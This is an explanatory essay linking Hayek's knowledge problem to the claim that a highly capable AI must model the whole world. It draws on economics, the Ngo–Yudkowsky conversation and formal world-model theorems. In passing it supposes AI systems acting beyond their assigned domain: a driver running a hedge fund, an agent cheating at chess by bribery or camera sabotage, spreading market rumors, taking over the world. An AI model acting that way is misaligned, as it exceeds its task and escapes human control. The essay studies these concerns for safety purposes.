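# Hayek's knowledge problem and whether a capable AI must model the whole world

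## What Hayek argued and what his argument is used to answer

The knowledge problem is a point about planned economies that the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek developed in the 1930s and 1940s. The facts needed to run an economy are scattered among many people, and no single mind ever has them all. The best-known statement of the problem is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a short article on how prices let strangers coordinate their decisions. Economists have argued about the article ever since. In recent years it has also entered debates about artificial intelligence, partly because it suggests a reply to the claim that a very capable AI would have to model the whole world.

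That claim is the whole-world modeling argument. Its premise is that everything in the real world affects everything else, and its conclusion is that an agent that excels at any real-world task must have a model of the whole world, so high capability cannot stay in one domain. The reply is that a shopkeeper can prosper for forty years without a theory of the world economy. She knows her customers, her stock and what her suppliers charge, and a failed harvest on another continent reaches her as a higher price on an invoice. If she doesn't need a model of the whole world, a very capable AI may not need one either.

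Some people hope to make AI safer by building systems that outdo every human at one useful job, such as designing chips or finding drugs, but understand little else. People could control such a system more easily than one that also understood finance, politics and the psychology of its operators. If the whole-world modeling argument holds, this is not a stable option, because whatever made the system superhuman at its job would also have given it the knowledge to act everywhere else.

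Arbital's *Real-world domain*, an entry in an online reference work on AI risk, defines a domain as a class of problems that an AI program can be aimed at, such as recognizing faces, playing chess or driving a car. Each domain has characteristic actions. A robotic driver may have to cope with deer, burst tires and bad sensors, but it acts only by steering and changing speed. The entry contrasts it with a robotic driver that runs a hedge fund and hires a human chauffeur with the profits. The second driver does its job, but the only domain wide enough to contain its methods is the whole real world. Confinement means keeping an agent's aims and effects within its assigned task or domain. The hedge-fund driver still has the aim its makers gave it, but its effects extend far beyond driving.

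A world model is the information inside an agent that it uses to predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. A cook who expects the milk to boil over unless she turns down the heat has a small world model of a stove. A planner is an agent that chooses actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes, like a commuter who estimates how long the journey would take by bus and by train and takes the quicker one. Economists often use "planner" for a government office that directs an economy, which this report calls a planning board. An interface is a limited point of contact that lets an agent deal with something without knowing its inner workings. Someone who sends a parcel deals with the postal service through an address label and a fee, without knowing about its sorting machines or truck routes.

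The commuter example shows that planning requires a model of some part of the world. Her model covers two routes and a clock. The two sides disagree about how much of the world the model must cover once the agent becomes very good at its task, and how far interfaces can stand in for the rest.

### The dispute over socialist planning

Hayek was writing about governments. His article came late in the socialist calculation debate, which Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, opened in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises considered an economy in which the state owns all the means of production, such as land, factories and machines. People there may still buy consumer goods with money, but nobody buys or sells machines because they all have the same owner, so machines can have no market price. A manager choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one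 then has no common unit for comparing the resources each would use. Mises concluded that rational economic calculation was impossible under full socialism.

The most interesting answer came from two socialist economists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who accepted that an economy needs prices but denied that it needs private owners to get them. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* recounts that Lange entered the debate in 1936 and 1937 with a scheme he called market socialism, in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set their prices. *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, by the economist David Friedman, describes how the board would find the right prices. The board proposes a list of prices. Households spend their income and choose their jobs as they would in a free market. State firms produce up to the point where marginal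 cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. If the price of a pair of shoes is 10, a factory makes another pair if that pair costs 9 but not if it costs 11. If more shoes reach the shops than people want to buy, the board lowers the price, and if there are too few, it raises it. It keeps adjusting prices this way by trial and error.

Lange's scheme assumes that people can do their jobs with limited knowledge, which matters a great deal for the AI question. His shoe manager knows his own costs and a few prices, and isn't expected to know why people want shoes. The board doesn't need to survey everyone's tastes either, because it infers them from gluts and shortages. Lange and Hayek disagreed about whether a board could produce good prices, but they disagreed much less about how little a person needs to know once good prices exist.

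Karadimas (2023), in *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*, points out that Mises tied the knowledge needed for calculation to private property, which confines his case to socialism, while Hayek treated knowledge as a difficulty in its own right. The difficulty can therefore also arise in a democracy with private property, whenever officials regulate something they know too little about. This generality allowed later writers to apply Hayek's argument far outside the debate over socialism.

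### The argument of 1945

Hayek begins by conceding that if one mind had all the relevant information, knew everyone's preferences and had complete knowledge of the available means, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved. Their solution is that the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods must be the same in all their uses. That rate is how much of one good a user would give up for a little more of the other. Suppose one bakery would give three kilos of butter for a kilo of sugar, and another would give up a kilo of sugar for anything over one kilo of butter. Both gain if they trade a kilo of sugar for two kilos of butter, so the original allocation was not the best one. When the rates are the same everywhere, no such trade remains.

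Hayek says society faces a different problem, because nobody has the data from which this calculation starts. The knowledge exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. He calls all economic activity planning, so for him the dispute is over who should do it: one authority for the whole economy, many separate people in competition, or monopolies, a halfway house that he says few people like when they see it. The better system is the one that makes fuller use of what people already know. Which one does so depends on whether it is easier to bring all the scattered knowledge to a central authority or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans to everyone else's.

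Which is easier depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek grants that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, by which he means knowledge of general rules. Local knowledge, what someone knows about their own circumstances of time and place, is another matter. His examples are a machine that stands partly idle, a surplus stock that could bridge an interruption in supply, and the shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers. He thought that his contemporaries looked down on such knowledge and regarded those who profited from it as faintly disreputable. It also travels badly. To send it to a planning board as statistics, officials must lump together things that differ in location or quality, and that difference may be exactly what decides the case. (Later readers add that some of it is tacit: people show it in skilled action and cannot fully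 put it into words.)

The speed of change makes this worse. Hayek argues that economic problems arise only because things change, and that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. A planning board could gather facts slowly if it could keep to one plan for years, but because conditions keep changing, decisions have to go to the "man on the spot", who sees the change and knows what is available to meet it.

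Hayek is explicit, however, that decentralization alone does not solve the problem. The man on the spot cannot decide well if he knows only his own surroundings. He has to fit his decisions into what the rest of the economy is doing, so he needs some source of information about it. Hayek also grants the premise that the argument for whole-world modeling starts from, writing that almost anything that happens anywhere in the world might affect the decision this man ought to make.

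He then argues that the man does not need to know about any of it as such. It does not matter to the man why buyers want more screws of one size than another this month, or why paper bags are easier to get than canvas ones. He needs to know how much harder or easier it has become to get the things he uses, relative to one another, and how urgently other people want the things he makes. He learns this from prices. In Hayek's example, when tin grows scarce, its users need to know that they should economize on it, but not why it is scarce. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials, and he considers this economy of knowledge the most significant fact about the price system.

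Hayek's claim is more modest than some of its admirers suggest. He says that people's adjustments to prices are probably never perfect and that prices work less well as they become more rigid. He is impressed that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to.

### Two claims that readers often merge

Hayek argued that no central mind can hold all the knowledge an economy uses, and that no participant needs to. Readers tend to conflate these two claims, but either could be true without the other. If some future computer gathered every fact about the economy, the first claim would be false, but a shopkeeper would still do well with just her invoices. If prices were useless, so that every sensible purchase of tin required a study of the mines, the first claim would still be true, but the second would be false and everyone would buy badly.

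Recent arguments over Hayek and computers show why the distinction matters. In May 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked on Twitter whether Hayek would have been happy with central planning if planners' computing power had improved tremendously. Albrecht (2023), in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, answered that at least one key part of Hayek's case does not depend on computing power, because people in markets need little information however good or bad the computers are. Kiesling (2023), in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, also rejected Acemoglu's reading, arguing that the obstacle is cognitive because nobody has access to other people's minds and a faster machine does not provide it. Albrecht's objection would hold even if the claim about central minds, which Kiesling defends, were false.

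Hayek's argument might not hold against a capable enough AI. He writes in one place that the data can never be given to a single mind, and in another that a single mind with all the information is just conceptually possible. Karadimas takes him to have shown that this is impossible in practice, while leaving open the possibility of an omniscient mind or machine. Lange took up that possibility late in life, when he described the market as a computing device of the pre-electronic age, a remark that the Cosmos Institute quotes and disputes in *AI won’t fix central planning*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI lets a headquarters store and copy local knowledge, which would weaken the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

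The reply to the whole-world modeling argument rests mainly on the claim about participants, so it does not need the claim about central minds. It has to show that an agent can do excellent work without a model of the whole world. An AI that could acquire such a model would not undermine the reply, as long as it did not need the model to do the job.

Hayek also describes a single mind that controls a small, self-contained economy and has all its data, which is closer to an AI than the shopkeeper is. He argues that even this mind would not trace every connection each time it had to shift a few resources. It would instead give each scarce resource a number that sums up the resource's importance in the whole scheme, and consult those numbers. So even a mind with all the data would want to economize on knowledge, as people with limited knowledge do.

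Hayek attaches two conditions to this. He is talking about small changes, and the numbers need a source. His imaginary mind derives them from its own complete data, while the shopkeeper gets hers from a market in which thousands of other people have already acted on what they know. An AI that bought and sold at market prices would be in her position, and it would need no model of the whole economy only because other people's trades were already producing those prices.

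### From planning boards to AI

Hayek wrote about people and planning boards. His "man on the spot" is a plant manager, a shipper or an estate agent. Others later applied his argument to AI, and much of that work concerns government and business, as does the exchange between Acemoglu and his critics. Before it was applied to AI, the argument had long been used outside the debate over socialism. Acemoglu (2023) observed in an essay that for decades it supplied the basis for rejecting all kinds of regulation.

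Hayek gives some support for taking the argument beyond economics. He thought the same problem arises with language and most of our cultural inheritance, since people constantly use symbols and rules they do not understand, and through them draw on knowledge they do not have. But he was describing people, who have to rely on such knowledge. A shopkeeper cannot learn the whole world economy, and neither can the shopkeepers she competes with. Her success is good evidence that a person can do well on local knowledge and prices, but weaker evidence about a machine that could learn far more than she can and whose makers want results no human has achieved.

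## The claim that real-world skill requires a model of the whole world

How far the shopkeeper's example carries over to machines depends on why anyone would expect a machine to need more than she does. The whole-world modeling argument gives a reason in three steps:

1. In the real world, success at a task depends on causes outside the task's own domain.
2. An agent that excels at the task must therefore model those causes.
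3. An agent with such a model can plan over everything in it, so its abilities extend beyond the domain.

A coffee importer's profit depends on frosts in Brazil, port strikes, exchange rates and changing tastes. If the argument is right, an AI that imported coffee better than anyone else would have to model all of these. It could then use the same model to speculate in currencies or start a rumor about a strike.

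Hayek granted step 1 but rejected step 2, denying that the man on the spot has to know about distant events as such. If he was right, an agent can excel with a narrow model, and step 3 then gives it only a narrow range of things to plan over.

The three steps are a reconstruction. Several texts come close, but none discussed here sets them out in this form, and the differences affect how much Hayek's reply can achieve.

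### What the proponents wrote

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* comes closest to step 1. Its companion entry, *rich domain*, calls a domain "rich" when its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search, and when its known rules do not let people prove that some outcome is out of reach. The companion entry arranges examples from logical tic-tac-toe, through logical chess and Go, to the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go, because a player in an actual room can do much more than mark squares. Arbital makes the same point about chess, where a player could win an actual game by annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, moving pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

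The list shows that causes outside the board can decide a game, but not that a strong player must know about them. Chess programs that output only legal moves beat every human player without information about referees or cameras. Arbital also mentions an exception to its own rule. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the moon, but an AI presumably could not isolate a controllable effect of that pull. So "everything affects everything" is a weaker premise than it sounds, because an outside cause matters to an agent only if it makes a difference that the agent could detect or use.

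The closest source for step 2 is a long text conversation from September 2021 between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky, who was much more pessimistic than Ngo, argued that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behavior. He compared an agent that models its surroundings with a book of regulations for a bureaucrat. To work as well as the agent, the book would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". Ngo later asked about an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky replied that if the plan was powerful and people could not have devised it themselves, "the agent had to understand lots of complicated things in reality" to invent it.

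"Lots of complicated things" is less than the whole world, and he was discussing extreme tasks, ones powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that work in the open air. He accepted that AI systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without being general enough even to try to take over the world. He also thought someone could plausibly build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that had little agency.

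Yudkowsky thought science was more dangerous than mathematics, partly because scientific hypotheses are about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model it. Designing experiments also requires planning, since the scientist must look for set-ups whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. Ngo answered that modeling the real world is a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to people running around in physical bodies. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would be meaningfully less dangerous if it only analyzed data from a particle collider that it had neither built nor run, but he could think of no way to use such an AI to save the world.

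The exchange also contains an objection to the word "must" in step 2. Ngo summarized Yudkowsky's view as being that an AI will need to be able to search in a general way to solve very hard problems. Yudkowsky corrected him: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." His claim was about which systems developers are likely to build first with the methods they have. When they discussed an AI that was superb at designing nanomachines but not at understanding and manipulating people, he said, "Perhaps, but not by default".

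He explained this with a comparison to cars. An AI that drives red cars never has to drive a blue one in order to do its job. But whatever training taught it to drive red cars would almost certainly have taught it to drive blue ones too, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. This is a different route to the conclusion that high capability will not stay in one domain. It relies on shared skills, while step 2 relies on knowledge that the task requires. Hayek's reply does not affect the argument from shared skills, since a shopkeeper's ability to manage on invoices tells us nothing about what else she could learn to do. (The breadth that AI systems gain from general training is evidence about this second route.)

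Ngo then suggested measuring the pressure toward breadth by comparing how much extra reward a nanoengineering AI would get from starting to model humans with how much it would get from becoming better at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky replied that human abilities did not arise that way. Evolution rewarded chipping flint and outwitting rivals, and the brains that resulted could later build nuclear power plants, though evolution had never selected for that. This answers the worry about shared skills well, but Ngo's question is still the right one for step 2, which is a claim about what an agent gains by knowing more.

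### The good regulator theorem

Neither man offered a proof, but others have tried to prove something like step 2. The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People usually cite it for the claim that anything that can control a system must in some sense be a model of that system. If that were true in a strong sense, an AI that controlled a supply chain would have to contain a model of the supply chain and of whatever disturbed it.

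The theorem does not support this claim. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby proved only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpreted that policy as a model. But a deterministic policy can ignore the state altogether. Suppose a greenhouse keeps its steadiest temperature when the vent stays half open in all weather. A vent stuck half open would then be a perfect regulator and, on this interpretation, a model of the weather.

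### What Richens and colleagues proved

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a version of the claim that rules out the rusty vent. They were also responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can act intelligently by looking and reacting, without learning any representation of its surroundings. The shopkeeper does something similar when he checks the invoice instead of studying the harvest.

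The setting is a simplified world called a controlled Markov process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, which the agent sees completely, and the agent has at least two actions. The probabilities of moving from one state to another, called transition probabilities, depend only on the present state and the action. They never change, a condition called stationarity. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities.

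The agent receives goals, and the simplest kind is to bring about a given state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to repair a machine through a series of operations or else find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, written *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent:

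P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The same proportional bound must hold for every goal up to depth *n*. The definition requires nothing else, so it covers agents of any design or training.

The proof extracts the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot in a corridor can push a door, which opens with some probability P that we want to learn. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button, after which the door must open at most 20 times in 50 pushes, or a red button, after which the door must open more than 20 times. The robot can always return to the corridor for another push, so its only real decision is which button to press, and a competent robot chooses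 the one with the likelier outcome. We then repeat this with thresholds of 21, 22, and so on. The robot presses red at low thresholds and green at high ones, switching near the typical number of openings in 50 pushes. If it switches at about 30, P is about 0.6.

Nobody has to look inside the robot for this to work, and the robot never has to state a probability. Its choices are enough. Richens and colleagues proved that an estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

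|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of this kind has one sub-goal for the button and two for each push, one for making the push and one for its result. A depth of 11 therefore allows 5 pushes, and a depth of 101 allows 50. With δ at zero, the bound equals √(P(1 − P)/N) for N pushes, which is the standard error of an opinion poll with N respondents. The bound shrinks as N grows, so agents that can handle longer goals reveal more.

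For a door that opens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound on the estimate's error is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, at a depth of 11. The estimate could lie anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, so the agent's choices reveal little. At a depth of 101 the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07, and the estimate must lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. Even an agent that performs poorly needs a model if its goals are long enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at a depth of 1,001 its bound is also about 0.07.

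The theorem guarantees less about rare events. If the door opens once in a hundred pushes, the bound at a depth of 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents which are less than perfect or have limited horizons need only sparse models covering the more common transitions. This weakens the theorem's support for the whole-world modeling argument, because many of the distant causes in that argument are rare. For example, an importer can do very well for years without estimating how likely a canal is to close.

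The paper also tests the method on agents that violate its assumptions. The agents were trained on records of random behavior in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, with longer records used to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle. This suggests that the conclusion does not depend on the assumptions holding strictly. But a world with 20 states is tiny, and the experiment does not show how the method would work on an agent that runs a warehouse.

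A second theorem covers agents that must reach the goal state immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent can be perfect at such goals while its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. Part of the reason is that choosing the likelier of two doors requires knowing only which is likelier. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 lead to the same choice as 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only for goals that have several parts and take several steps. A shopkeeper makes an immediate choice when she picks the cheaper of two invoices for the same goods, but not when she orders in September for December.

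### The 2026 extension

Real agents often randomize, and they rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases. For agents that act partly at random, the proof needs δ below one half, because an agent that chose between the red and green buttons by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the estimates still converge on the true probabilities as the goals get longer, but the bounds are looser than for deterministic agents.

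Cifuentes also showed that the agents can be less general than Richens and colleagues had assumed. Richens and colleagues used goals that combine a very large number of alternative sequences. Cifuentes proved a similar result for goals with just two alternatives, and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to log *n*/*n*.

Cifuentes points out that his result for worlds the agent sees only in part is odd, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case the best an agent can do is use its knowledge to press the right button first, then wander at random until it happens to have made enough pushes. This works because the goals refer to the true states of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out. It also depends on the agent having unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

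He adds that if the goals were about what the agent observes, the agent would not need to know the underlying world to be optimal. He leaves open how much of the world could then be recovered from its choices. This matters for Hayek's reply, because a shopkeeper's goals are mostly about things she can see, such as money in the till and goods on the shelf.

### How much of the world counts as the environment

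Richens and colleagues' theorem is the best formal support for the whole-world modeling argument. It establishes that a sufficiently capable and flexible agent models its environment, however its makers built it. But the proof is the same whether the environment's states describe one shop or the whole planet. A shopkeeper who knows how her sales respond to her prices and how quickly her milk goes sour has a world model in the theorem's sense.

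Richens and colleagues' theorem also assumes an agent that can pursue many different goals in its environment, while the whole-world modeling argument starts from an agent that excels in one domain. To recover the probability that a door opens, we need an agent that is competent at goals about that door. An AI that only imports coffee never has to achieve goals about mines flooding, so the proof doesn't require it to know how mines flood. Richens and colleagues apply their result to generalists, saying that training an agent to generalize across a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

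A defender of step 2 could answer that some single jobs are already general. Someone who runs a large company must handle lawsuits, strikes, rivals and floods, so excelling at that job may require the kind of flexibility the theorem assumes. That seems right, but the same argument is much less plausible for designing a chip. The theorem therefore supports step 2 to the extent that a job involves many different goals about many different parts of the world.

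A further difficulty is that the theorem assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities never change, whereas Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change. If a shop's description covers only its own shelves and customers, the probabilities will shift whenever something happens outside, such as a factory closing down the road. Including the factory in the description, then whatever made it close, and so on, can make them fixed again. This is the most persuasive argument from the theorem to the claim that an agent must model the whole world. Richens and colleagues also cite an earlier result, by Richens and Everitt, that supports this argument. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, one that also represents which things cause which. Adapting in this way takes strictly more knowledge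 than pursuing new goals in an unchanging environment.

The theorem offers firmer support for step 3. An accurate world model contains enough information to work out a good course of action for any well-defined objective in that environment, even one the agent was never trained to pursue. But as the paper stresses, the proof establishes only that the information is present in the agent's behavior, and an agent might never use it to plan. Yudkowsky made a related point to Ngo about a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. He argued that it would become dangerous as soon as someone gave it the real situation as its hypothetical, with no change to its workings. Even so, a planner can use only the model it has, so step 3 cannot show that the model covers the whole world.

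In principle, the method could also help show how far a particular AI's model extends. An examiner could give a coffee-importing AI either-or goals about politics or medicine and see whether its choices matched the real odds. If they did, the AI would have information about those fields, even if its makers hadn't intended it to. A mismatch would prove less, because an agent can know a lot about the world and still choose badly. Richens and colleagues accept that their method may underestimate what such an agent knows.

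### When a coarse description is enough

Every practical model leaves things out. Nobody models a shop molecule by molecule, for example. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, and that different models can describe different parts at different levels of detail, depending on what helps with prediction and decisions. Hayek's reply therefore raises the question of when a description as coarse as "my own stock and today's prices" is good enough. None of these papers answers that question for a trader, so the condition that follows is an inference from their definitions.

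A coarse description of the world is enough when two conditions hold. The agent's goals must be expressible in terms of the description, as Cifuentes's remark about observations suggests. The next state of the description must also be predictable from its present state and the agent's action, so that knowing more about the world would not improve the prediction. Let *f*(*s*) be the description of a full state of the world *s*. If *f*(*s*) = *f*(*t*), then for every action and every description *x*, the chance of moving to a state with description *x* must be the same from *s* as from *t*. Probability theorists call this second condition lumpability, because *s* and *t* can be lumped together without making these predictions worse.

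When the condition holds, the description behaves like a small world of its own. If it also meets the other assumptions, the theorem applies, and a competent agent has to model how stock and prices change. The theorem does not require the agent to model frosts and strikes, because they are not part of the description.

An example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose coffee normally costs an importer $10 a kilo but costs $14 today. She can buy now or wait a week, which would cost her $1 a kilo in lost sales. The chance that the price will still be $14 next week is 95% if a frost caused the rise and 50% if a port strike did. Otherwise, the price will return to $10.

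| Cause of the rise | Expected price next week | Expected cost of waiting and then buying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | $13.80 | $14.80 | Buy now at $14 |
| Strike | $12.00 | $13.00 | Wait |
| Unknown, equally likely | $12.90 | $13.90 | Wait |

Her stock and today's price are the same in both cases, but the futures differ, so the description fails the test. If she knows only the price, she waits, which costs her 80 cents a kilo when the cause is a frost. That happens half the time, so knowing the cause would be worth 40 cents a kilo to her on average.

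She could make up much of the loss without a model of ports or weather. One way is to remember past prices. A price that has stayed at $14 for two months is unlikely to be caused by a strike that has an even chance of ending each week. Zhu notes that history can remain useful to an agent that does not know how its environment works, even if the agent sees the present state completely. Another way is to add a number to the description, such as a supplier's quote for delivery next week. If the quote is close to $13.80 after a frost and close to $12 during a strike, the importer can choose correctly without knowing which happened. This leaves the question of whether real prices are sufficient signals, meaning that they carry everything about the rest of the world that matters for a decision.

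In practice the condition will rarely hold exactly, so the size of the loss matters. At 40 cents a kilo, an importer who buys 50 kilos would gain $20 from knowing the cause, which might not be worth an afternoon of research. One who buys 5,000 tons would gain $2 million and would look into it. Knowledge of outside causes is therefore worth more to an agent that handles more business. It is also more worth acquiring if the agent can learn easily, as an AI may. This seems the best case for step 2 that does not claim necessity. It implies that highly capable agents will tend to have broader models than shopkeepers do, but only until learning about another cause would take more effort than the improvement in results is worth. That is close to the comparison Ngo proposed for the nanoengineer.

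Scale can break the condition in another way. A buyer of 50 kilos can treat tomorrow's price as independent of her purchase, but a buyer of 5,000 tons may move the price, and her rivals may change their plans when they notice. The next state of her description then depends on what those rivals know and want, so she has a reason to model them as well.

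## How a price stands in for its causes

The coffee importer was deciding whether to wait, so she lost money by watching only the price. A frost and a strike had led to the same price today but to different prices next week. Hayek's tin users only have to decide how much to buy today, which is simpler. He thought it "very significant" that they need not know whether tin is scarce because a mine has failed or because someone has found a new use for it. He gave no numbers, but his claim is easy to check with some.

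### The tin example with numbers

Suppose a firm turns *x* units of tin into goods worth 20√*x* dollars and pays *w* dollars for each unit. The square root gives it diminishing returns: 4 units make goods worth $40, but it takes 16 to make goods worth $80. Its profit is

20√*x* − *wx*

One more unit of tin adds about 10/√*x* to the value of the goods. The firm gains by buying more as long as this is more than the price *w*, so it should stop when the two are equal, at *x* = (10/*w*)². At a price of $2 it buys 25 units, makes goods worth $100 and keeps $50. At $2.50 it buys 16 units, makes goods worth $80 and keeps $40. If it still bought 25 units at the higher price, it would keep only $37.50.

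Suppose 100 such firms share a market with 2,500 units of tin for sale. At $2 they want to buy exactly that amount. The table compares this case with one in which a flood cuts the supply by 900 units, and one in which alloy makers arrive who will buy 900 units at any price up to $5.

| Event | Tin left for the 100 firms | Price at which they want exactly that much | Each firm buys |
|---|---|---|---|
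| None | 2,500 | $2.00 | 25 |
| A mine floods | 1,600 | $2.50 | 16 |
| Alloy makers arrive | 1,600 | $2.50 | 16 |

A manager who sees only the price of $2.50 cuts his order to 16 units in either case. He should pay nothing to learn the cause, since he would order 16 units whatever it was. The price is therefore a sufficient signal for his decision, even though he can learn very little about the world from it and could not infer the flood.

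Somebody has to know the cause of a price change. The mine's owner knows that he has less tin to sell, and the alloy makers know what they can use it for. The price moves because they act on what they know. As Hayek describes it, the effect then spreads to tin's substitutes and to the substitutes of those substitutes, because people's limited fields of vision overlap enough for them to pass it on.

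The price also has to change before it is useful. On the morning after the flood, tin may still cost $2. The 100 firms will then try to buy 2,500 units when only 1,600 are available, and a manager who relies on the price will plan to use tin he cannot get.

### What a sufficient price requires

In general, a firm's profit depends on its action *a*, on local facts *l* and on the state of the rest of the world *s*. A price is enough when *s* affects profit only through the price:

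profit = *v*(*a*, *l*) − *w*(*s*) × *a*

The best action then depends only on *l* and *w*(*s*), so any two states of the world with the same price have the same best action. In the tin example, *l* is the number 20, which reflects factors such as the firm's furnace and the skill of its workers. A firm with a better furnace, whose goods were worth 30√*x*, would buy 36 units at $2.50. Neither firm has to tell anyone its number. The coffee importer needed today's price to predict next week's, but these firms don't, because their decisions concern only today.

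The formula depends on four conditions, each of which real markets sometimes fail to meet. The firm must be a price-taker, because otherwise *w* would change with the size of its order. Everything relevant must have a price, including any harm the firm does to its neighbors. The decision must concern only the present, so that profit doesn't depend on future prices. And people must honor their trades, since a manager who doubts that his tin will arrive has to know something about the seller as well as the price.

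Even when all four hold, one price is rarely enough. The number 20 already includes a second price, that of the finished goods. If the firm makes 20√*x* cans and sells them at *q* dollars each, its best purchase is (10*q*/*w*)². Suppose more expensive tin raises the price of cans from $1 to $1.10. The firm should then buy about 19 units at $2.50 rather than 16. The manager needs to know *q*, *w* and the price of any other input, but he still doesn't need to know why any of them changed.

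### How few messages an economy needs

One firm can manage with little information, but that does not prove that a price system needs less communication overall than any other arrangement. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had studied with Hayek in London, posed the question mathematically. *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (Mount and Reiter, 1974) summarizes the framework he first published in 1960. Each person initially knows only their own preferences, resources and technology. People exchange messages by fixed rules, responding only to the messages and to what they themselves know. A final rule turns the messages into trades. Markets and central planning both fit this description, as do systems nobody has tried.

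Hurwicz asked which of these systems reach efficient allocations, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. He also asked how large a message space they need, which is roughly how many separate numbers their messages must contain.

Albrecht explains the count with a market of six people. Three buyers value a good at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers can supply it at a cost of $0, $1 and $2. An all-knowing oracle announces a price of $1.50 and says that the buyers at $3 and $2 and the sellers at $0 and $1 should trade. Each person checks the announcement against their own value or cost and accepts. Because everyone accepts, an outsider who knows none of the values or costs can be sure that the allocation is efficient. The oracle has to announce six numbers, the price and five people's trades, because the sixth person's trade follows from the others.

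The same count works for larger economies. An economy with *N* people and *L* goods, including money, needs *L* − 1 prices, since only relative prices matter. Each person's trade takes another *L* − 1 numbers, since their budget fixes the last one. The final person's trade follows from everyone else's, so the total is *N*(*L* − 1). Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, compares this with asking everyone to reveal their preferences in full, which would take infinitely many numbers because a preference covers every possible combination of goods. A thousand people trading 50 goods need 49,000 numbers, but each person has to read only the 49 prices and their own trade.

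Hurwicz showed that no system that respects the initial division of knowledge can use fewer numbers and still be efficient for the same range of economies. Mount and Reiter proved a version that also covers messages that aren't lists of numbers. Their theorem applies to economies where a finite number of people exchange a finite number of goods and produce nothing. The range must include economies where everyone has Cobb-Douglas preferences, meaning that each person spends a fixed share of their wealth on each good. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result to economies with production, including firms like the tin users, as long as no firm has increasing returns to scale.

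The theorem also needs a technical condition, because a single number has endlessly many digits and could in principle encode a thousand prices. Mount and Reiter therefore require messages to respond to people's circumstances in a regular way, and they show that without this condition the competitive process no longer has the smallest message space. The condition is reasonable, because a small error in transmitting such a packed number could change its meaning completely. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, found that the result is true under some definitions of size and false under others, and argued that the most appealing definition is one under which it is true.

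Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, went further and showed that any system that meets his conditions with a message space of the minimum size is equivalent to the competitive process. The system must always reach efficient allocations, leave each person at least as well off as they started, and let people respond only on the basis of their own circumstances. Its message space must also satisfy stricter regularity conditions than Mount and Reiter's.

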